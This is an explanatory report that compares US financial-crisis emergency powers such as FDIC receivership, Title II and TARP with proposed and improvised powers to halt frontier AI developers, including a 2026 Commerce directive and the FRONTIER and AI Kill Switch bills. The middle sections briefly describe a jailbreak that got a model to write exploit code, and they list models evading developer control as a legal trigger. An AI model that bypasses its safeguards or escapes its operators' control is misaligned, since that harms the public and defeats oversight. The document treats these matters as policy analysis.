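# Orderly Liquidation Authority and other financial-crisis standby powers as a template for halting a frontier AI developer

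## What are standby crisis powers, and why compare a failing bank with a dangerous AI project?

A standby crisis power is an emergency power that a legislature writes into law in advance, for officials to use only when a stated trigger occurs. The United States has several for its financial system. Congress created or rewrote the main ones in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a crisis in which officials had no legal way to take over a large failing financial company unless it was a bank. In 2026 members of Congress introduced bills that would give the government a somewhat similar power to order a company to stop developing, running or releasing a dangerous AI model. Financial law is a natural template to consider because it already lets officials take a private company away from its owners in an evening. It is less clear whether the template fits, because banks and AI developers endanger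 outsiders in quite different ways.

### Runs and contagion

A bank's depositors can ask for their money back at any time, but the mortgages and business loans funded by that money are repaid over years. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* (2018), traces the fragility of banks and similar firms to this mismatch and to their heavy borrowing, which means shareholders' money funds only a small fraction of the firms' assets.

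A bank has $100 in loans, $92 in deposits and $8 of shareholders' money. It is solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes. A rumor then leads depositors to ask for $32. The bank has no spare cash, so it sells loans in a hurry, and buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar. It has to sell $40 of loans to raise the $32, and the $8 loss wipes out the shareholders. The bank now has $60 of loans and owes depositors $60, so any further sale at that price would leave it unable to repay the last depositors in full. Withdrawing early therefore makes sense even for someone who thought the bank was sound before the rumor. This is a bank run, and firms without depositors can suffer one too, as the investment bank Bear Stearns did in March 2008 when short-term lenders stopped renewing their loans to it.

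Trouble then spreads from firm to firm, a process economists call contagion. Small banks keep deposits at larger ones, and large banks, securities firms and insurers owe one another money through derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else. Hurried sales push down the prices of assets that other firms also hold, and lenders who have seen one firm fail examine similar firms more closely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the panic can eventually ruin institutions that were solvent when it began, and the losses reach households and employers who never dealt with the first firm.

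### Bankruptcy and receivership

An ordinary American company that cannot pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy in a federal court, and the filing stops its creditors from collecting. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells what the company owns and pays creditors in order of rank. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it negotiates a plan to restructure its debts, and its creditors vote on the plan class by class. Either route can take years.

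Americans once wound up banks in much this way. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026), a law review article on the post-2008 powers, reports that in the half century or so before 1933 it took about six years to unwind a failed bank, after which depositors got back only part of their money. Depositors knew this and rushed to withdraw their money at any hint of trouble, so the slow procedure itself helped cause runs.

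The problem is worse for a large financial company because the court's freeze traps money that other firms need that week. Derivatives counterparties can mostly cancel their contracts and sell the collateral at once, so the freeze holds back only the other creditors. The Congressional Research Service quotes Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, as fearing that a Bear Stearns bankruptcy would "lock up the cash of many other creditors, potentially for years."

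The alternative is a receiver, an official or agency that takes control of the failed company in place of its owners and managers. For insured banks, the receiver is nearly always the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress founded in 1933 to insure deposits. According to the FDIC's resolutions handbook (2025), the receiver acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, officers and directors. It can transfer the bank's assets and debts to another bank without the consent of a court, another agency or the bank's contract partners. It can repudiate burdensome contracts, typically within 180 days, and ask for a pause of up to 90 days in lawsuits involving the bank. The receiver also makes the first decision on each disputed claim, which a judge would do in bankruptcy, and courts can review its actions only in limited circumstances.

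The two procedures also start differently. Most companies in bankruptcy chose to file, whereas a bank's regulators decide whether to close it.

### From Friday to Monday

On the evening of Friday, November 27, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that regulates national banks, closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana. The bank had $5.9 billion in assets and was the largest American bank to fail since April 2024. First Citizens, another bank, had already agreed to take over its business. Customers could still write checks, withdraw cash and use their debit cards through the weekend, and branches were due to begin reopening on Saturday (Percival, *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years*, 2026). All 22 would be First Citizens branches by Monday (Associated Press, *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024*,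 2026). The FDIC put the cost to its insurance fund, which banks pay for, at $1.83 billion. Few people outside the region had reason to notice. It was the seventh American bank failure of the year (Cameron, *United Fidelity Bank Collapse*, 2026).

The weekend is the public end of a longer process. According to the FDIC handbook, it begins when the agency that chartered the bank warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. FDIC staff collect the bank's records, have specialists value its loans, and invite healthy banks to bid. Bidders must first sign confidentiality agreements, because news of the sale could start a run. Sealed bids ideally arrive a week or two before the closing date, and the law requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. The process generally takes up to 90 days when a bank is running out of capital, and much less when it is running out of cash.

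*Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 crisis, describes the fixed order of events on the day a bank is closed. The chartering agency revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The whole bank enters receivership, and whatever the buyer has agreed to take passes to it immediately. The receiver then sells the remaining assets and pays claims. If no suitable buyer is found in time, the FDIC can pay insured depositors directly or run the bank temporarily as a "bridge" bank.

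The FDIC has had a lot of practice handling bank failures. Zhang counts 3,520 since 1933, with only five calendar years free of them, and in about 71 percent of cases another bank bought the business. The routine's speed makes it attractive as a model, but that speed depends on months of access to the bank's records, a buyer who wants the business, and staff who have done it before.

### Three emergency powers

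This routine covers insured banks, but not a parent company that owns a bank alongside, say, a securities dealer and a dozen foreign subsidiaries. FDIC officials said in a podcast that they think of the newer power, Title II, as a tool for the parent company (FDIC, 2024). Three emergency powers matter here.

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, also called Orderly Liquidation Authority, lets the government appoint the FDIC as receiver of a failing financial company when its bankruptcy would seriously harm the country's financial stability. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) calls this authority a backup to bankruptcy, and the government has not yet used it.

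In "unusual and exigent circumstances," Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the central bank, make loans beyond its ordinary lending to banks. These loans keep firms operating and leave their owners in place, unless the loan terms require a change.

The systemic risk exception releases the FDIC from the least-cost rule when following that rule for a failed bank would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Officials used it in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, to protect depositors whose balances exceeded the insurance limit.

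| Power | Who acts | On whom | With what tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II | The Treasury secretary decides, after consulting the President and on the recommendation of two agencies; the FDIC carries it out | A failing financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system | Seizure, a temporary bridge company, then sale or wind-down |
| Section 13(3) | The Federal Reserve | Borrowers that its ordinary loans to banks do not reach or do not help enough | Emergency loans |
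| Systemic risk exception | The Treasury secretary decides, after consulting the President and on the recommendation of at least two-thirds of the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve | A failed insured bank | Costlier protection than the least-cost rule allows, such as a guarantee for uninsured deposits |

Of the three, only Title II takes a company away from the people who run it, so it most resembles an order to halt an AI developer.

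### What an AI halt would stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. To train a model, the company runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, often for months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Its staff then test the model, write code with it and use it in research on its successors before the company releases it. The company may let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on computers it controls, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download.

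A government could order a stop at any of these stages, and the effects would differ a good deal.

- **Training.** A halt here wastes expensive computing time and gives rivals a chance to catch up, but it cuts off no customer. The company can save the half-trained model and resume later. A bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, which Barrett (2026) covered in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, takes aim at development itself.
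- **Internal use.** This is the hardest halt to enforce, because no customer would notice a violation. It matters most if the danger lies in what the model does inside the company, for instance with access to the company's own code and computers.
- **Public release.** Stopping a launch keeps the model from the public but leaves it on the company's servers, where staff can still use it and thieves can still try to steal it. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before release; Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

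Withdrawing a model that is already public abruptly cuts off every business that has built it into its work, much as a bank's customers would be cut off if its branches stayed shut on Monday. If other people already have copies of the weights, an order to the developer does not affect those copies.

The AI Kill Switch Act spans these stages. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that the basic questions about kill switches remain open: who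 activates them, what they turn off, and when that would be justified. The financial powers at least have written answers to all three questions.

### The case for the comparison, and its main weakness

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that risk can build up inside several frontier developers at once, that this problem resembles, at least in structure, the one bank regulators faced after 2008, and that governments can borrow the regulators' design if they adapt it carefully. Its proposals concern reporting channels and safety buffers, so the case for extending the comparison to seizures and halts rests mostly on inference from how the two industries work.

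One reason to extend standby powers to AI developers is speed. A run can empty a bank faster than a court can schedule a hearing, and a model that has escaped its operators' control or fallen into an attacker's hands might do its damage just as quickly. Another reason is secrecy, because depositors cannot inspect a bank's loan book and the public cannot inspect an unreleased model. In both cases, officials need inside information before the emergency. They also need to act without warning, since a leak could start a run on a bank or tempt someone at an AI company to copy the weights before the order arrives. Finally, shareholders in either kind of company can lose no more than they invested, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit, so owners have reason to accept risks that the public would refuse.

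The small number of firms helps too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the companies at the frontier instead of individual models, because any threshold that defines a "frontier model" soon goes out of date. The paper concedes that its premise, that these companies' practices pose unique risks, is contestable. If the premise holds, officials could study each company and prepare for it in advance, as they do with the largest banks.

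The main weakness of the comparison is that regulators seize a bank because it is failing, whereas an AI developer might be solvent, profitable and growing fast when it is ordered to halt. Bank law can therefore use a numerical trigger. Regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a dangerous model. The shareholders of a failed bank lose something already worth little, and its directors often cooperate, even passing a resolution that lets bidders inspect the books. The owners of a thriving AI company would have billions of dollars at stake, and so a strong reason to go to court.

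Another difference is that a failing bank does harm when it stops operating, while a dangerous model does harm by continuing to run. A bank's receiver therefore works to keep the useful parts open. Seizing an AI developer on Friday would achieve nothing if the same model was running under new management on Monday. Most bank failures end in a sale to a healthy competitor, but selling an AI developer that way would only transfer the hazard to the buyer.

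Still, banking law distinguishes failing banks from merely dangerous ones less sharply than this suggests. The FDIC handbook notes that since 1991 the agency has been able to close a bank that operates in an unsafe manner, conceals its records or willfully violates a cease-and-desist order. These grounds concern conduct, and they look like a better starting point for an AI trigger than insolvency does. But they apply to banks, which accepted close supervision in exchange for a revocable government charter and federal deposit insurance, and AI developers have made no such agreement.

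## What did the United States do in 2008 without a power to seize a failing financial giant?

In July 2008 the FDIC took over IndyMac, a savings and loan in the Los Angeles area, as it would any failed bank. Nobody in government had a similar power over an investment bank, an insurance group or a money market fund. When those began to fail, officials lent them money, looked for buyers, interpreted old statutes broadly and, in the worst weeks of the panic, asked Congress for $700 billion.

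### Bear Stearns and the plan that could not be proposed

In mid-March, the Federal Reserve kept Bear Stearns going with a loan that Zhang puts at $12.9 billion while officials arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase. To complete the sale, the Fed added a $29 billion non-recourse loan, according to Massman's *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014). A non-recourse lender can claim only the collateral, so the Fed had in effect taken on the risk that Bear's mortgage assets would lose value. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers."

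After the rescue, the Treasury looked for a better option. Swagel, an economist who worked there throughout the crisis, wrote a "break-the-glass" memo with a colleague that spring (Swagel 2009). The four options it listed were to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The two men had in mind a $500 billion fund. All four options needed approval from Congress, which the Treasury did not seek. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would create such a fund, let alone create one and leave it unused. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Ben Bernanke could ask only by announcing that the financial system was about to collapse, and Swagel writes that "by then it could well be too late."

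### A seizure power five weeks old

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to buy and guarantee mortgages. Together they had $5 trillion in liabilities, and investors assumed that the government stood behind them. When their share prices sank in early July, the Treasury could not take them over on its own. According to Swagel, existing law required congressional approval for a takeover, and the companies might well have defeated the attempt because their regulator had just called them adequately capitalized.

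On July 13, Paulson asked Congress for authority to lend to the companies and buy their shares, and for a stronger regulator. Congress agreed, and President Bush signed the law on July 30. The new regulator could put either company into conservatorship without consulting Congress. A conservator takes control of a company to keep it running, whereas a receiver winds it up. Paulson hoped that just having these powers would calm investors, but it did not, and he used them on September 7. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and took a 79.9 percent stake in each.

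Bankers from Morgan Stanley went through the books and found both companies deeply insolvent. Winning over the regulator's examiners took time, because they had supervised the companies for years and found it hard to admit how wrong things had gone. Officials then had to persuade the managers to give in without a lawsuit. Paulson's one threat in reserve was to say publicly that he could not in good conscience put taxpayers' money into the companies, which would probably have finished them. A profitable AI developer would presumably have much less to fear from such a statement.

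### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

A week later Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with heavy losses on real estate, failed. Its short-term lenders had pulled out, and a sale to the British bank Barclays fell through on Sunday, September 14, because British regulators insisted on a shareholder vote that would have taken a month or two. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 the next morning.

Officials have said ever since that the law left them no choice. Section 13(3) at the time let the Fed lend to a firm like Lehman only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke told Congress in April 2010, in testimony reproduced by the website beSpacific, that Lehman needed substantial capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and that no agency had the authority to provide capital.

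The most thorough challenge comes from Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. In his simplest argument, Lehman had about $570 billion in assets, realistically valued, and about the same in debts, of which $115 billion were unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once and Lehman could have sold nothing, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion and would have had $570 billion of assets to pledge. Ball thinks that in practice $88 billion would have kept Lehman going for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing lending program for investment banks would accept. Ball (2018), in *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support*, revised these figures to $84 billion and $114 billion, which still leaves a margin of $30 billion.

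He also searched the records of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy and found little about collateral and nothing about legal obstacles under Section 13(3). On September 23, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. Bernanke first blamed the collateral two weeks later. He has since said he regrets the earlier testimony. According to *Bernanke: Fed could do nothing to save Lehman* in The Independent, he had feared that admitting the Fed's limits would deepen the panic. That explanation is believable, but he gave no figure when the official inquiry into the crisis asked him in writing how large the shortfall was.

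The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown goes further in *Why the Fed's Assertion that a Lehman Bailout Would Have Been Illegal is Wrong*, on the blog Notice & Comment. He argues that the statute's phrase "to the satisfaction" has its plain meaning, and that Congress had left the judgment to the Fed. In his view, the Fed acted legally when it refused the loan but could also have legally made it.

On the other side, *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a post on the economics blog Money & Banking, doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis. Swagel takes a middle position, conceding that the Fed could in principle have lent against assets Lehman had not already pledged. He thinks this would not have saved the firm and would have concentrated the losses on its other creditors, but that it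 might have allowed a more orderly end.

Ball seems to have the stronger argument about what the law permitted, but a weaker one about what would have happened next. Even on his account, a loan could only have given Lehman more time, and it would have left the firm's managers in charge. Whether or not the Fed could have lent, no official had the legal power to remove those managers, impose losses on creditors in an orderly way, or move the sound parts of the business into a new company. If Ball is right, there was also a failure of will, which new legal powers do not fix. He concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave it to the Fed, and that political hostility to bailouts influenced him.

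### AIG and the money market funds

On Tuesday, September 16, a day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. Treasury officials thought AIG's failure would hurt far more households than Lehman's, and only the Fed had money available. Government support eventually reached $182.3 billion, and a group of shareholders later sued over the terms.

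By then a run had begun on money market funds, which few people had been watching. These funds take in savers' cash, lend it for short periods to companies and governments, and aim to keep each share worth exactly $1. The oldest, the Reserve Primary Fund, had put 1.2 percent of its holdings into Lehman's debt, which was enough to make investors ask for $10.8 billion back on Monday and $29 billion more on Tuesday. The run spread to other funds, which stopped buying the short-term debt that ordinary companies sell to cover bills and payroll.

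Paulson did not think he could wait for Congress. On Friday, September 19, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds using $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which dates from 1934 and exists to steady the dollar against foreign currencies. The Treasury's lawyers reasoned that a collapse of the American financial system would affect the dollar. Wallach's *When We Fought the Law, and the Law…Went Quietly* quotes the Treasury's general counsel calling this "a bit of a legal stretch." The guarantee worked, and hardly anyone complained. Two weeks later Congress prohibited the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again, but did not restrict other novel uses of it.

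### Three pages and a failed vote

Earlier that week Paulson had told his staff that Congress would have to explicitly endorse any larger rescue. On Saturday, September 20, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft. It would have let the secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on terms he chose. The Los Angeles Times, in *Bailout tab*, put the sum at 5 percent of the country's annual output. Section 8 would have made the secretary's decisions "non-reviewable" by any court or administrative agency.

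Swagel insists that the Treasury meant the draft as a starting point and calls its brevity a communications mistake. Senate Democrats objected to the lack of court review. JURIST, in *Senate Democrats fault lack of judicial review in Bush financial rescue proposal* (2008), also reported a worry that Congress would be handing its constitutional power over spending to one official.

The negotiated bill released the money in stages and limited executives' pay. It also gave the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, in the companies it helped. Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to oversee the program. The bill dropped Section 8, and courts could set aside arbitrary decisions, but the law barred most injunctions, so a judge could seldom stop a purchase in advance.

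The House rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a temporary increase in the deposit insurance limit, from $100,000 to $250,000, and passed the new version on October 1. The House passed it on October 3, and President Bush signed it the same day. The money would go through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP.

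The draft became law in thirteen days, which is very fast for Congress but slow compared with a bank run. The stock market is a poor measure of the harm done by the delay, because it kept falling after the law was in place. The Dow Jones index lost 18 percent in the following week, and banks charged one another still more for loans. Passing the bill on September 29 might have spared investors one terrible day without changing much else. Swagel points to a different harm. To get the votes, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the country that disaster was close, and then people watched Congress fail to agree. He thinks this helped frighten households and firms into cutting their spending, although he also thinks much of the slump would have come anyway. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm. The longer delay probably began in the spring, when the Treasury had its options on paper but no prospect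 of getting them through Congress.

### From mortgage assets to bank shares

The Treasury never bought mortgage assets from the banks on the scale it had described. As confidence in the banks fell in early October, Paulson decided that buying their shares would do more good per dollar, since a bank can support many dollars of loans with each dollar of shareholders' money. He announced the change on October 14, starting with $125 billion for nine large institutions. The program eventually put about $205 billion into more than 700 banks, according to Zhang. In November, Paulson dropped the asset purchases.

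The switch was legal because the law defined "troubled asset" broadly. Besides mortgages, the term covered any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. Baily and Litan (2008) pointed out that this allowed the Treasury to buy securities directly from banks that needed capital, and urged it to do so. Swagel denies that there was a bait and switch, saying that Paulson intended to buy assets. But he adds that a proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House, because opponents would have called it nationalization.

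TARP's broad wording let officials correct a poor plan in eleven days, without asking Congress to vote again while the market was falling. It also let them do something that, according to an insider, Congress would have refused to approve. Officials later used the same wording to extend TARP to the car industry, after a separate rescue bill had failed in the Senate.

The narrower provisions also worked poorly. To prevent "unjust enrichment," Congress barred the Treasury from paying a seller more than the seller had paid for an asset. This discouraged investors from buying mortgage securities from banks early to resell to the government, even though the aim was to get those securities off the banks' books. Anyone drafting a power to halt AI development would face the same choice between preventing unjust enrichment and achieving the law's aim, and would do better to make it before an emergency.

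### The defense of improvising

TARP's defenders have a good financial case. Zhang reports that the government paid out $443.5 billion of the $700 billion and that the program's lifetime cost, after repayments and other income, was $31.1 billion. The money fund guarantee made a profit. But the loans and share purchases could have gone much worse, so the final cost is only partial evidence that the decisions were sound.

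In *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, an essay for Law & Liberty, Wallach writes that he first saw the rule of law as a casualty of the crisis but largely changed his mind as he studied it. He argues that people will accept legally doubtful action if they think it necessary, trust the officials involved, or can hold them to account afterwards. He finds improvisation understandable in March 2008, but harder to excuse by September and harder still once it had continued into the next administration.

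TARP also had the consent of legislators who knew what the emergency was, which a law passed years in advance cannot have. House members voted on it twice, a month before an election. Their consent has some value, but they gave it under threat, and to a plan to buy mortgage assets.

Gordon and Muller (2010) drew the opposite lesson from that autumn and argued for a standing source of emergency money. Wallach would combine the two approaches by giving the Treasury secretary a discretionary fund of about $50 billion, requiring the president to back each decision, and having Congress review it promptly afterwards. A similar arrangement could work for a halt order, with a short initial stop that lapses unless Congress votes to extend it.

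Improvising would probably be harder against an AI developer than it was in 2008, when it mostly meant giving money to companies that desperately needed it. Lawyers can find an old statute that makes a fund available, and few recipients will sue to stop the payment. A company that wants to keep training its model would immediately challenge a stretched reading of the law. The closest parallel in 2008 was the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson had explicit statutory authority for it and still wanted an airtight case before he acted.

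## Which powers to halt an AI developer exist or have been proposed?

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced two new AI models off the market. Congress had never passed a law for halting an AI developer, so officials used export law, much as the Treasury had used a currency fund created in 1934 to rescue money market funds in 2008. In July, members of the House introduced two bills that would create a power specifically for halting AI developers.

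### The directive of June 12

Three days earlier, the frontier developer Anthropic had released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems.

A letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to two of its models. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

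The department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Officials can send one without first consulting the public, and according to the legal site Just Security, they had fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

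Neither ground fitted the directive well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the directive covered every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. It was also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since a customer abroad receives only answers and the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

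Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that access to a model gradually gives away its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because Commerce's rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that an individual answer might be a controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, and he considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But his theory most naturally supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such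 answers.

### What the two sides said had happened

The government's public account came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein reports it, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted only after the company refused.

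Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different picture. In it, Anthropic says that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the danger. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and could also be found by other public models. Anthropic later acknowledged that researchers at Amazon had found the technique, and that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including some much less capable ones.

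Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. Still, it named the models it had compared, so its claim is fairly easy to check, and the government published nothing comparable. It remains unclear whether the company refused to fix the jailbreak. The government's motives are also hard to judge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive in public, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Officials may have had good reasons for all of this, but they were not required to put them in writing.

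### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 American institutions got the model back, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. The exemption for employees addressed a side effect Rozenshtein had noticed, that the order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Fable stayed offline until July 1, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls and nineteen days after the letter arrived.

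In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter made the release depend on such promises, including one to look for and address security problems proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. He publicly described the aim as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

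Maldonado mainly objects that the two sides settled the matter in private letters without publishing a standard for imposing or lifting such a ban. She thinks the government should have disclosed the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for a fix, and escalated only if the fix failed. She also wants officials to show, before restricting an American model, that the same ability is not already available from foreign models or from models whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, the restriction drives customers to systems that American officials cannot shut down.

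Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the lawsuit came from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada. So improvised halts may be easier to impose than 2008 suggests, at least when they are short and leave the company with other products to sell. An order to stop training for several months would give a developer much more reason to sue. Officials may not need an order. On June 26 another developer said it was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

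Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter came.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. Much of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

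The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of behavior:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
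- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means present or impending, so the secretary could act before anyone is hurt. The power covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Unlike the bill's audit rules, it has no minimum for revenue or spending, so it could apply to a company that has never sold anything.

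The June jailbreak probably would not have met this test. By Anthropic's account, the technique produced nothing close to a billion-dollar risk. The company also said that other models could do the same, which might have helped its case because the bill counts only help that is not publicly available. But the bill's separate exemption for public information applies only when people can get the information from a source other than an AI model of this general type. A court would have to decide whether dangerous help counts as publicly available when several competing chatbots provide it.

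The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both by giving written reasons if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts. To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last up to 90 days. The bill also provides for a quick administrative hearing and later court review.

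For example, if the secretary served a provisional order on March 1, it would lapse by April 15. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14, for a total halt of 135 days. The secretary could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time making a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill sets no limit on renewals.

Each order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the risk is no longer imminent, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. The June directive contained none of these requirements. The secretary could also restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard, instead of ordering a complete shutdown.

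The order binds whoever takes over the developer's business. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This partly addresses the problem of selling a dangerous AI project to a competitor, because the buyer would be bound by the restrictions too.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Anyone who violated an order binding on them could face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

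### The only lawful route

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or the President could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed any other way.

The clause seems aimed at improvised action like that taken in June, although it might not have prevented it. Commerce based its letter on national security and foreign military intelligence, and an official who wanted to avoid section 8 could cite the same grounds. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

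The clause would also, oddly, leave officials with fewer options against a severe threat than a moderate one. It does not apply when the danger is too small or too distant to count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could still try export law or any other available power in those cases, but would have to use section 8 once the danger met that threshold. That is tolerable if section 8 works well, and its provisional orders do look quick to issue. But in 2008 the Treasury depended on being able to change its plan within days, and Congress would give up some of that flexibility before anyone had tried the new power.

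### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is meant to ensure that developers can carry out a shutdown order. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

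The duty applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the model must have been worth more than $100 million at market prices. The duty would not apply to a laboratory that kept its models to itself, however dangerous they were.

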